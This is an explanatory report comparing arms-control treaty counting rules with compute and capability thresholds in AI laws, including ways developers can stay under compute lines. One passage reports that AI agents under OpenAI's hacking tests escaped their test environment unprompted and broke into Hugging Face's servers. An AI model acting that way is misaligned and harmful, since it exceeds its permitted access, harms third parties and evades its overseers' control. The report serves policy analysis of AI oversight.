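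That finding needs care because the victors imposed the most inspection on the countries with the strongest reasons to cheat. The comparison would therefore make inspection look useless even if it had prevented a good deal of cheating. Japan also understated its tonnage under a treaty it had negotiated, and no inspector measured its ships.

### SALT I counted launchers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers on land (usually silos, which are concrete-lined shafts) for intercontinental missiles. It also capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and each side could reach its cap only by retiring older launchers (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972).

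The negotiators chose to limit launchers because each side could count them from space. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces an official American account, explains that much research had gone into checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Silos take many months to build and are easy to photograph, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

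By then a single missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. These were called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the talks opened in 1969, a year late, and the United States used the delay to test MIRVs successfully, five years before the Soviet Union did. The agreement did not limit MIRVs and expressly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles.

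The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles without adding any launchers.

| US missiles | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads before MIRV | Late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| On submarines | 656 | 656 | about 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,300 |

Some of this had happened before the agreement. By official American estimates, which include weapons on bombers, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in mid-1972 and 9,200 in early 1979, while the Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to 5,000.

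Both governments knew about MIRVs in 1972 and neither wanted to give them up, so this was not avoidance through a gap that the drafters had missed. The United States wanted to keep its lead, and the Soviet Union wanted to catch up before accepting limits. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces an account that calls the agreement a "holding action" to allow time for further talks. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Henry Kissinger's office prepared for the summit, list the expected criticism that nothing had been done to reduce the offensive threat. Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

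### A missile that was not "heavy"

The Soviet Union does seem to have avoided a limit with one missile. The Interim Agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". The American delegation asked for a definition, was refused, and then declared unilaterally that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy.

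The two sides did agree to limit the size of silos. Their dimensions were not to grow "significantly", which both delegations took to mean by more than 10 to 15%. But increasing both the depth and the diameter by 15% would increase a silo's volume by about 52% (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52).

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union put a missile known in the West as the SS-19 into silos that had held the SS-11. The new missile weighed about twice as much and carried six warheads. This was lawful under the agreed text. American critics called it a violation, but it broke only the American statement, which the Soviet Union had never accepted. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, defined a heavy missile by its launch weight and the weight it could carry, and limited increases in a silo's volume to 32%.

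### How START I put a number on each missile

Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* reports that in 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed to allow each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). To determine which missiles counted toward the lower limit, the 1979 treaty classified them by type. If a state had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even one that carried a single warhead. The Soviet Union also agreed to count all the launchers in two missile fields as launchers of MIRVed missiles, since silos for different missiles there looked the same from above.

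The 1979 treaty never came into force, but START I, signed in 1991, took the idea further and attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. A Minuteman III counted as three, an SS-19 as six and the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, as ten. Each side multiplied these figures by its number of deployed missiles and added its bombers, and the total could not exceed 6,000. Fifty SS-18s therefore counted as 500 warheads, however many they carried. Inspectors could visit a missile base at short notice and look under the nose cone of a chosen missile to check that it held no more than its attributed number.

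Attribution let the parties limit warheads they could not see by counting the missiles and bombers that carried them. It deliberately undercounted the weapons on bombers. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, although it might hold sixteen weapons or more. Negotiators accepted this because bombers take hours to arrive and a government can recall them, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. The treaty also did not count warheads in storage, so a state could take warheads off its missiles, store them and put them back later.

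Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union each started with more than 10,000 warheads under START I's counting rules, and by December 2001 the United States and Russia were each below 6,000. A silo stopped counting only after its owner had destroyed it under the treaty's procedures, and the other side could verify the destruction.

### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other agreement signed in Moscow in May 1972, limited defences against missiles. It allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. It also banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty defined an ABM system as one built to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles,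 their launchers and radars.

The negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job. In a side document, Agreed Statement D, they provided that limits on any future system "based on other physical principles" would be "subject to discussion" and agreement.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. Two years later his administration put forward a new reading of the treaty, developed by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. Sofaer argued that "currently consisting of" limited the definition of an ABM system to the technology of 1972, so the ban on developing space-based systems did not cover lasers. In his view, only Statement D dealt with such devices, and it required only talks about limits, so the United States could develop and test them in space.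 He reasoned that Statement D would have been unnecessary if the main treaty already covered lasers.

German lawyers had made much the same argument from the 1899 declaration on gas. Sofaer's opponents, including Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that the treaty defined an ABM system by its function, and that "currently" introduced the parts that performed that function in 1972. Statement D still served a purpose under this reading. The treaty allowed research and testing at fixed sites on land, so somebody might invent a laser for such a site, and the statement made clear that the inventor could not deploy it without an amendment. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating records and the Senate's debates, and concluded in 1987 that they supported the traditional reading.

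Sofaer's opponents had the better case. The treaty was of unlimited duration, and his reading would have let either side escape its main prohibition by inventing a new technology. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by writing "including but not limited to" instead of "currently consisting of", or by adding a sentence that applied the ban on space-based systems to any technology.

The administration claimed that its looser reading of the treaty was legally correct but said it would keep the research within the stricter, traditional reading. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. Domestic politics thus stopped this attempt at avoidance before any forbidden test took place. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

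The Soviet Union, meanwhile, simply broke the treaty. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards, because a radar deep inside could also guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a huge one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1989 they admitted the violation, and they later dismantled the radar. The excuse about purpose did not last because a radar's location and direction are hard to hide.

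### The test ban that left out underground tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow in August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country. The aims stated in its preamble are to end all nuclear testing eventually and to end radioactive contamination of the environment.

The treaty left out underground tests mainly because they were hard to verify. Aircraft could collect debris from an explosion in the open air thousands of kilometres away, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The American military chiefs also made a vigorous programme of underground tests a condition of backing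 the treaty.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty failed to slow weapons development. By the end of that year, the United States had carried out about 350 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union about 220. From 1964 until they stopped testing in the early 1990s, they carried out roughly 680 and 490 more, about twice as many as before. They used these later tests to develop the warheads for the MIRVed missiles of the 1970s.

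The treaty did much better on fallout. The average yearly radiation dose from atmospheric tests peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, roughly a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. The treaty doesn't account for all of this drop, since much radioactive material decays or washes out within a few years, and the peak followed an extraordinary burst of testing in 1961 and 1962. But without the ban there could have been more such bursts. France, which never signed, went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980, though both tested far less than the two superpowers had.

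The treaty plainly permitted moving tests underground, though there were some marginal breaches. A Soviet explosion in January 1965, meant to dig a reservoir, threw radioactive debris into the air, and monitors detected it over Japan. Some American tests also leaked across borders. Neither government pressed these cases very far, because each had leaks of its own to explain.

### Choosing what to count

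In most of these cases, countries moved their effort to the nearest thing without a limit: from battleships to heavy cruisers and then to large light cruisers, from missile launchers to warheads, and from atmospheric to underground nuclear tests. Costlow concludes from the naval treaties that arms control usually shifts competition instead of ending it. That is a fair prediction, but it doesn't cover how much competition shifts or how much harm it does afterwards.

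In 1930 the three main navies were allowed a total of 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, about a third of the 1,365,000 tons they were allowed in capital ships. Their rivalry continued on a smaller and cheaper scale. Underground tests gave weapons designers almost everything that atmospheric tests did, with far less harm to people living downwind. MIRVs were the bad case, because this substitute was more dangerous than the silos the treaty had limited. An extra silo would have added roughly one warhead, while a new missile in an old silo could add nine.

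Counting rules worked best when outsiders could see what was being counted and when it was closely related to the danger. The treaties differ on both points.

| Counted unit | Could outsiders check it? | How close was it to the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship tonnage | Poorly, since they relied on declarations | Fairly close |
| Gun calibre | Yes, but only for the guns then fitted | Fairly close |
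| Missile launchers (SALT I) | Yes, by satellite | Distant once missiles had MIRVs |
| Attributed warheads (START I) | Yes, by satellite and inspection | Close for missiles, loose for bombers |
| Explosions in the open air | Yes, from debris | Very close for fallout, distant for weapons development |

The unit a treaty counts can also become a worse measure of the danger over time. The number of launchers was a good proxy for the number of warheads in 1965 but a poor one by 1975, even though satellites could still count silos just as well. Limits on training compute face a similar problem when developers find other ways to improve a model.

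Negotiators often noticed the gaps quite soon. The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. But a treaty can't be amended unless the state exploiting the gap agrees, and by 1936 Japan had no reason to agree.

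## Setting a threshold on training compute

Governments that want to supervise the most capable AI models mostly identify them by training compute. Like ship tonnage in the naval treaties, compute is a single figure that the builder can calculate before starting and that outsiders largely depend on the builder to report. It also tracks ability to some extent. Researchers have found that performance improves predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters (the network's adjustable weights), a pattern known as scaling laws. The main AI laws set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. One company says most of the models it released in 2026 fall below the higher figure.

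### How to count the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), and the training algorithm then works back through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so the total is about six per parameter per token:

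training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly five times the EU's threshold and about half of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

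An inspector can check such a total against the hardware. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so Meta's total implies they ran at about a third of their peak. That is plausible, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

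For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU's threshold.

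Deciding what to count is harder with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts. Writing them takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, and adds 8 × 10^24 operations. Training on all of them adds another 2.4 × 10^25. The total is 4.8 × 10^25 if the law counts only the first stage of training, 7.2 × 10^25 if it also counts the later adjustments, and 8 × 10^25 if it counts the writing too. A statute that refers only to "computing power used to train" leaves the developer to choose among these figures.

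### The lines that legislators have drawn

| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, cumulative | None for the presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, after an amendment in 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
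| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently 10^26, on California's pattern | Apparently similar | Enacted |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | 10^25 | Under debate | Proposed |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if it has similar capabilities.

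California's act sets two tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act for ignoring its duties.

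New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with tests based on how much a company had spent on computing. The 2026 amendment replaced these with a revenue test like California's, and many older summaries of the act are therefore wrong about whom it covers.

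Two abandoned American rules still influence drafting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that exceeded the same threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047 would also have put duties on computing providers and auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act put them only on developers.

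Pistillo and Villalobos examined the training compute thresholds in the executive order, the AI Act and SB 1047 and found four ways to build a capable model without crossing them.

### Fine-tuning a model that starts below the line

Suppose a developer has a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Training a better one from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cross the threshold in an American-style law. If that law counts each run separately, the developer can instead give the old model another 4 × 10^25 operations of general training and call it fine-tuning. Neither run crosses the threshold, although together they use the same 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

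Adding the runs together could remedy this, but if every small adjustment counted, a hospital that adapted a very large model to its own records could become the developer of a regulated model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the computing that went into the original model.

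Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose to count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several combined. A model's error on test data varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident it is real. Under the scaling law they use, a 2% improvement takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144), which they round up to 15%.

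This is a reasonable way to catch disguised retraining. It is a weaker guide to danger, because test error averages over all kinds of text, while a harmful skill may be narrow. The paper itself cites a training method that greatly improved results on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. The paper also appears to overstate the rule's reach when it says the rule would cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 of fine-tuning to reach the American threshold, nearly six times its original training. A model fine-tuned with exactly 15% of its original compute crosses the threshold only if that original compute was above about 8.7 × 10^25.

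Current laws largely close this gap. The AI Act's threshold covers "cumulative" computation, which, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble), includes fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if its changes take more than a third of the original compute, a much higher threshold than 15%. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

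SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". This improves on SB 1047, which would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. SB 53 still leaves some doubt when two companies share the work. If one publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is over California's threshold. The second company can argue that it did not "train" a frontier model, since the first did more than four-fifths of the training. A drafter could prevent this argument by stating that whoever takes a model over the threshold counts as its developer.

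### Training a student on a teacher's answers

In distillation, the student model learns from its teacher's worked answers instead of starting from raw text, so it needs less computing to reach a given level of performance. Pistillo and Villalobos call this "model reuse", along with two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, trained agents teach a new agent a task, and the new agent can surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses the results of earlier reinforcement learning to speed up a new round.

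The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example can serve as the teacher. It generates a trillion tokens of answers, which takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on 15 trillion tokens, including those answers, which takes 2.7 × 10^24. The total is 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the EU's threshold. This excludes the 4.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher.

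Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for distillation reducing training compute by up to about tenfold. With its compute multiplied by ten, the student above would count as 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP and fall under the EU rule. The evidence for this multiplier is weak. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, a student took 50 times less compute than its teacher. Several of their examples compare the sizes of the two models rather than their training compute, and a student that matches its teacher on a few tests may be much worse at everything else. A flat factor of ten would cover many weak models and still miss a few strong ones.

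The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 took a better approach. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The clause depends on which model was distilled, so nobody has to estimate how much computing distillation saved. But a developer could distill any number of models from one just below the frontier threshold, and they would all fall outside the law. The 2026 amendment rewrote the act's definitions, so a drafter who wants to copy the clause should check whether it survived.

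Neither the EU nor California has a clause of this kind. The AI Act's recital counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which would include the 8 × 10^23 operations the teacher used to write answers. It does not mention the teacher's own training. SB 53 counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a student is normally a new model with its own weights, so its developer can say it did not modify a preceding model.

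Distillation is the most common of the four gaps in ordinary practice, and much of it is not meant to evade the rules. Companies distil large models because small ones are cheaper and faster to run, and they would do so even if there were no AI law.

### Growing a small model into a large one

Model expansion means enlarging a trained model, for example by adding layers, and then continuing to train it. The larger model keeps what the smaller one learned, so its developer skips part of the early training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

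A model might need 1.4 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch. If expanding a smaller model halves this, the developer uses 7 × 10^25 and stays under the American threshold, even counting the compute used to train the smaller model.

A law can address this by dividing the actual compute by one minus the fraction saved. But estimates of the saving vary enough to put the same model on either side of the threshold. At a saving of 20%, the model counts as 8.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. At 76%, it counts as 2.9 × 10^26, nearly three times the threshold. The model reaches the threshold at a saving of 30%, and nobody can say in advance whether a new method will save more or less than that. The developer, who would have the only good data, has an incentive to report a small saving.

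The laws in force only partly cover expansion. SB 53 treats an enlarged model as the result of a "material modification", and the AI Act includes the model's earlier training in the cumulative total, so both laws probably count all the compute the developer actually used. Neither adds the compute that expansion saved, and that may be the right choice. Adding compute for every efficient technique would soon lead to arguments about how the developer might otherwise have built the model, and the main advantage of a simple count is that people seldom need to argue about it.

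### Spending the computing after training

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each question, by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning or make thousands of attempts and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute to between 100 and 1,000 times the most economical level usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that raising it by a factor of 100,000 to a million cuts training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

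By that estimate, a developer could replace a model trained with 10^26 operations with one trained with 10^24 and stay far below every current threshold. Users would bear the cost instead. If an ordinary answer costs one cent to produce, one that uses 1,000 times the computing costs $10. No company could run a popular chatbot at that cost, but the expense does little to prevent serious misuse, since a criminal who wants to break into a bank would gladly pay $10 an answer. It also doesn't restrain a developer using the model for its own research.

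The paper recommends that regulators consider inference compute. This is awkward because training compute is fixed once training ends, while inference compute depends on the customer and the question. A workable clause would use the largest amount of inference the developer offers or uses itself. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and sells a mode with 1,000 times the normal inference, the law could treat the model as if its training had taken 2 × 10^27. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their ratios come from experiments not designed for this purpose, so a statute should not fix them permanently.

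None of the laws in the table counts the computing that a released model uses to answer questions. The AI Act counts inference only when its output becomes training data. This omission was minor in 2024 but has become serious now that reasoning models routinely use a lot of computing to produce answers.

### Claude models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The count also depends on which operations he included, since California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and Anthropic does a great deal of it. The claim supports Anthropic's case for a lower threshold, but it is also an admission that most of the models it released that year fell below the law's main threshold.

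If he is right, this looks like drift. There is no sign that Anthropic designed its models around the threshold, and it had strong commercial reasons to get more ability from less computing. Legislators had probably expected frontier models to use more computing over time. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 seemed set to cover the next generation.

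A company that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer under California's law when it releases a model below that threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to new frontier models. If Anthropic trained a Claude model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to publish a report for that model, however capable it was.

Legislators got a practical reason to worry about the threshold in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment without being told to and broke into Hugging Face's servers. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

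Governor Newsom then asked state agencies and a panel of experts how to strengthen the law, and released their report on 18 November. According to McCandlish, the report found that the 10^26 threshold by itself left incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in out of scope. OpenAI does not normally publish how much compute it uses in training, so outsiders can't easily check how far each model involved was from the threshold.

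Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 might not have brought the break-in under the reporting rules unless the drafter also changed the definition of an incident. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) observes that SB 53 sets a high bar for the incidents that companies must report. When a developer loses control of a model, the law requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured, and the agents at Hugging Face hurt nobody. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, and a lawyer might have argued that the break-in met that part.

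The state's recommendations cover more than the compute threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators could not introduce bills on these proposals before 7 December.

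### The dispute over a line at 10^25

In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal law on AI safety, and the company proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations, so the threshold is about 100 times too low for a rule about the most advanced systems. He argued that it would cover smaller firms and independent developers, and would give large laboratories an advantage over them because large laboratories could more easily absorb the cost of compliance.

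Sacks's figure is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's. If both are right, leading models take at least ten times as much computing to train as most of Anthropic's. That is possible, because Anthropic may have a few very large models and other companies may train differently. But outsiders cannot confirm either figure, so they are a poor basis for choosing between two thresholds.

Either threshold would cover models trained with 10^27 operations, so the dispute is about models between 10^25 and 10^26. Sacks says smaller developers make these models. On McCandlish's account, many of the year's Claude models, which come from one of the world's leading laboratories, may also be in that range.

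The effect of a 10^25 threshold also depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. On that assumption, Anthropic's proposal would restore roughly the coverage that California's legislators intended, without extending the law to weaker models. Slower improvement would support Sacks's position, since 10^25 would then cover models too weak to have been considered dangerous in 2024.

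Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have exempted students and hobbyists but covered a start-up with one good round of funding. In an earlier estimate, Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, which suggests something like $10 million for 10^25, and less as chips improve. They also counted fewer than ten developers worldwide with a model above 1.5 × 10^25 at the end of 2024, though the number has certainly grown.

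Whether the threshold harms that start-up depends on what the rule requires once a model crosses it. If the threshold serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended, it makes sense to set it low. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would only have to file a notification and run a set of standard tests, whereas a dangerous model below it would not be examined at all. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if crossing the threshold immediately triggered requirements for outside auditors and a shutdown system.

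*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for Newsom in 2025 after he vetoed SB 1047, also advised against relying on compute alone. According to Mondaq's summary, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a threshold should combine a model's abilities, its effects (such as its number of commercial users) and the level of risk, and the state should be able to update it. The legislature nevertheless chose compute and revenue a few months later, probably because a company can look up both figures, but it required the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need changing.

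An early draft of SB 1047 addressed drift more directly. It covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so a model would have stayed in scope even if better methods allowed it to be trained with less compute. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill. The clause would have given developers less certainty, because they would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

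### Regulating the developer instead of the model

All four gaps arise because the law applies to each model separately. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in 2025.

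They argue that the risks come from the developer's activities as a whole. A company can lose its model weights to thieves, use an unreleased system carelessly in its own research, or discover a dangerous method, even if no particular model has crossed a threshold. Banking regulators similarly supervise the whole bank, including its capital and controls, rather than waiting for an individual loan to exceed a certain size. Company size is also harder to manipulate than training compute. A laboratory can distil a model to get below 10^26, but it can't easily stop spending billions of dollars on research and remain a leading laboratory.

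The approach would cover the models McCandlish describes. Anthropic is a very large developer by any measure, so its duties would apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations as well as one trained with 2 × 10^26. A proposed California ballot measure, reviewed by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), took this approach. It would have created a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", which it defined by their research in California and their scale.

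SB 53 also tests company size, but does so to spare smaller companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added a revenue test, at first $100 million, to avoid burdening start-ups. They raised it to $500 million before the bill passed. A company must meet both this test and the compute threshold before the heaviest duties apply, so a firm with $50 billion in revenue escapes them if all its models took less than 10^26 operations to train. Requiring only one of the two would close that gap, but it would also bring in supermarkets and airlines with large revenues and harmless software. A test of research spending would work better as the alternative to the compute threshold, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on developing AI is usually one the law should cover.

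Developers can also evade company-based rules, most obviously through corporate structure. A developer could put its training team in a subsidiary with no revenue. SB 53 prevents this by adding the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same owner. But this test depends on control. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue moves its researchers to a new firm, keeps 40% of the shares without controlling it, and pays $300 million a year for the finished models. The new firm is probably not an affiliate, and its own revenue is below $500 million. A drafter could extend the rule to any company that pays for most of the training or has the main right to use the result.

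Revenue also lags behind research. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 isn't "large" until January 2028. Some laboratories have almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A test based on research spending would include such a firm, but it would also invite disputes over accounting, since a company can book the same engineer's salary under research or customer support and can pay for computing with shares instead of cash.

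No size threshold covers a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and the model came close to the best American models of its day on many tests. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. To find such a model, a regulator would have to test what it can do.

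## Setting a threshold on what a system can do

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it would cover a cheaply built but dangerous model and exempt a huge but harmless one. Its weakness is that someone has to measure the capability, and the result depends heavily on the method. The most detailed thresholds so far are in AI companies' own safety policies.

### From a harmful ability to a passing score

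Suppose a government wants a rule to cover any model that could break into hospital networks. The drafter has to describe an ability that can be tested, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Testers can't attack real hospitals, so the drafter chooses a substitute, such as 50 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must hack into a practice computer and find hidden text. The drafter then sets the score at which the rule applies, say 60%, and specifies who runs the test, because a developer that tests its own model benefits from a low score.

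The rule also has to state how hard the tester must try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best it can do, through better instructions, software tools, more time, repeated attempts or some fine-tuning. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each exercise in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving an exercise at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.8^n

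That comes to 59% for four attempts, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The same model falls just short of the passing score with four attempts and exceeds it with five. If the rule doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can choose four, even though a criminal can usually try as often as he likes.

### How companies word their thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the tracked abilities as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Abilities that OpenAI cannot yet test well, such as a model copying itself without permission, go into a separate research category,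 which leaves some of the least understood risks without a threshold.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* paraphrases the test for the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in multiple hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

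A lawyer could argue, for example, that an engineer restarting the model once counts as human intervention, or that a system the model broke into was not hardened. For now, OpenAI's own experts settle such questions, and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs.

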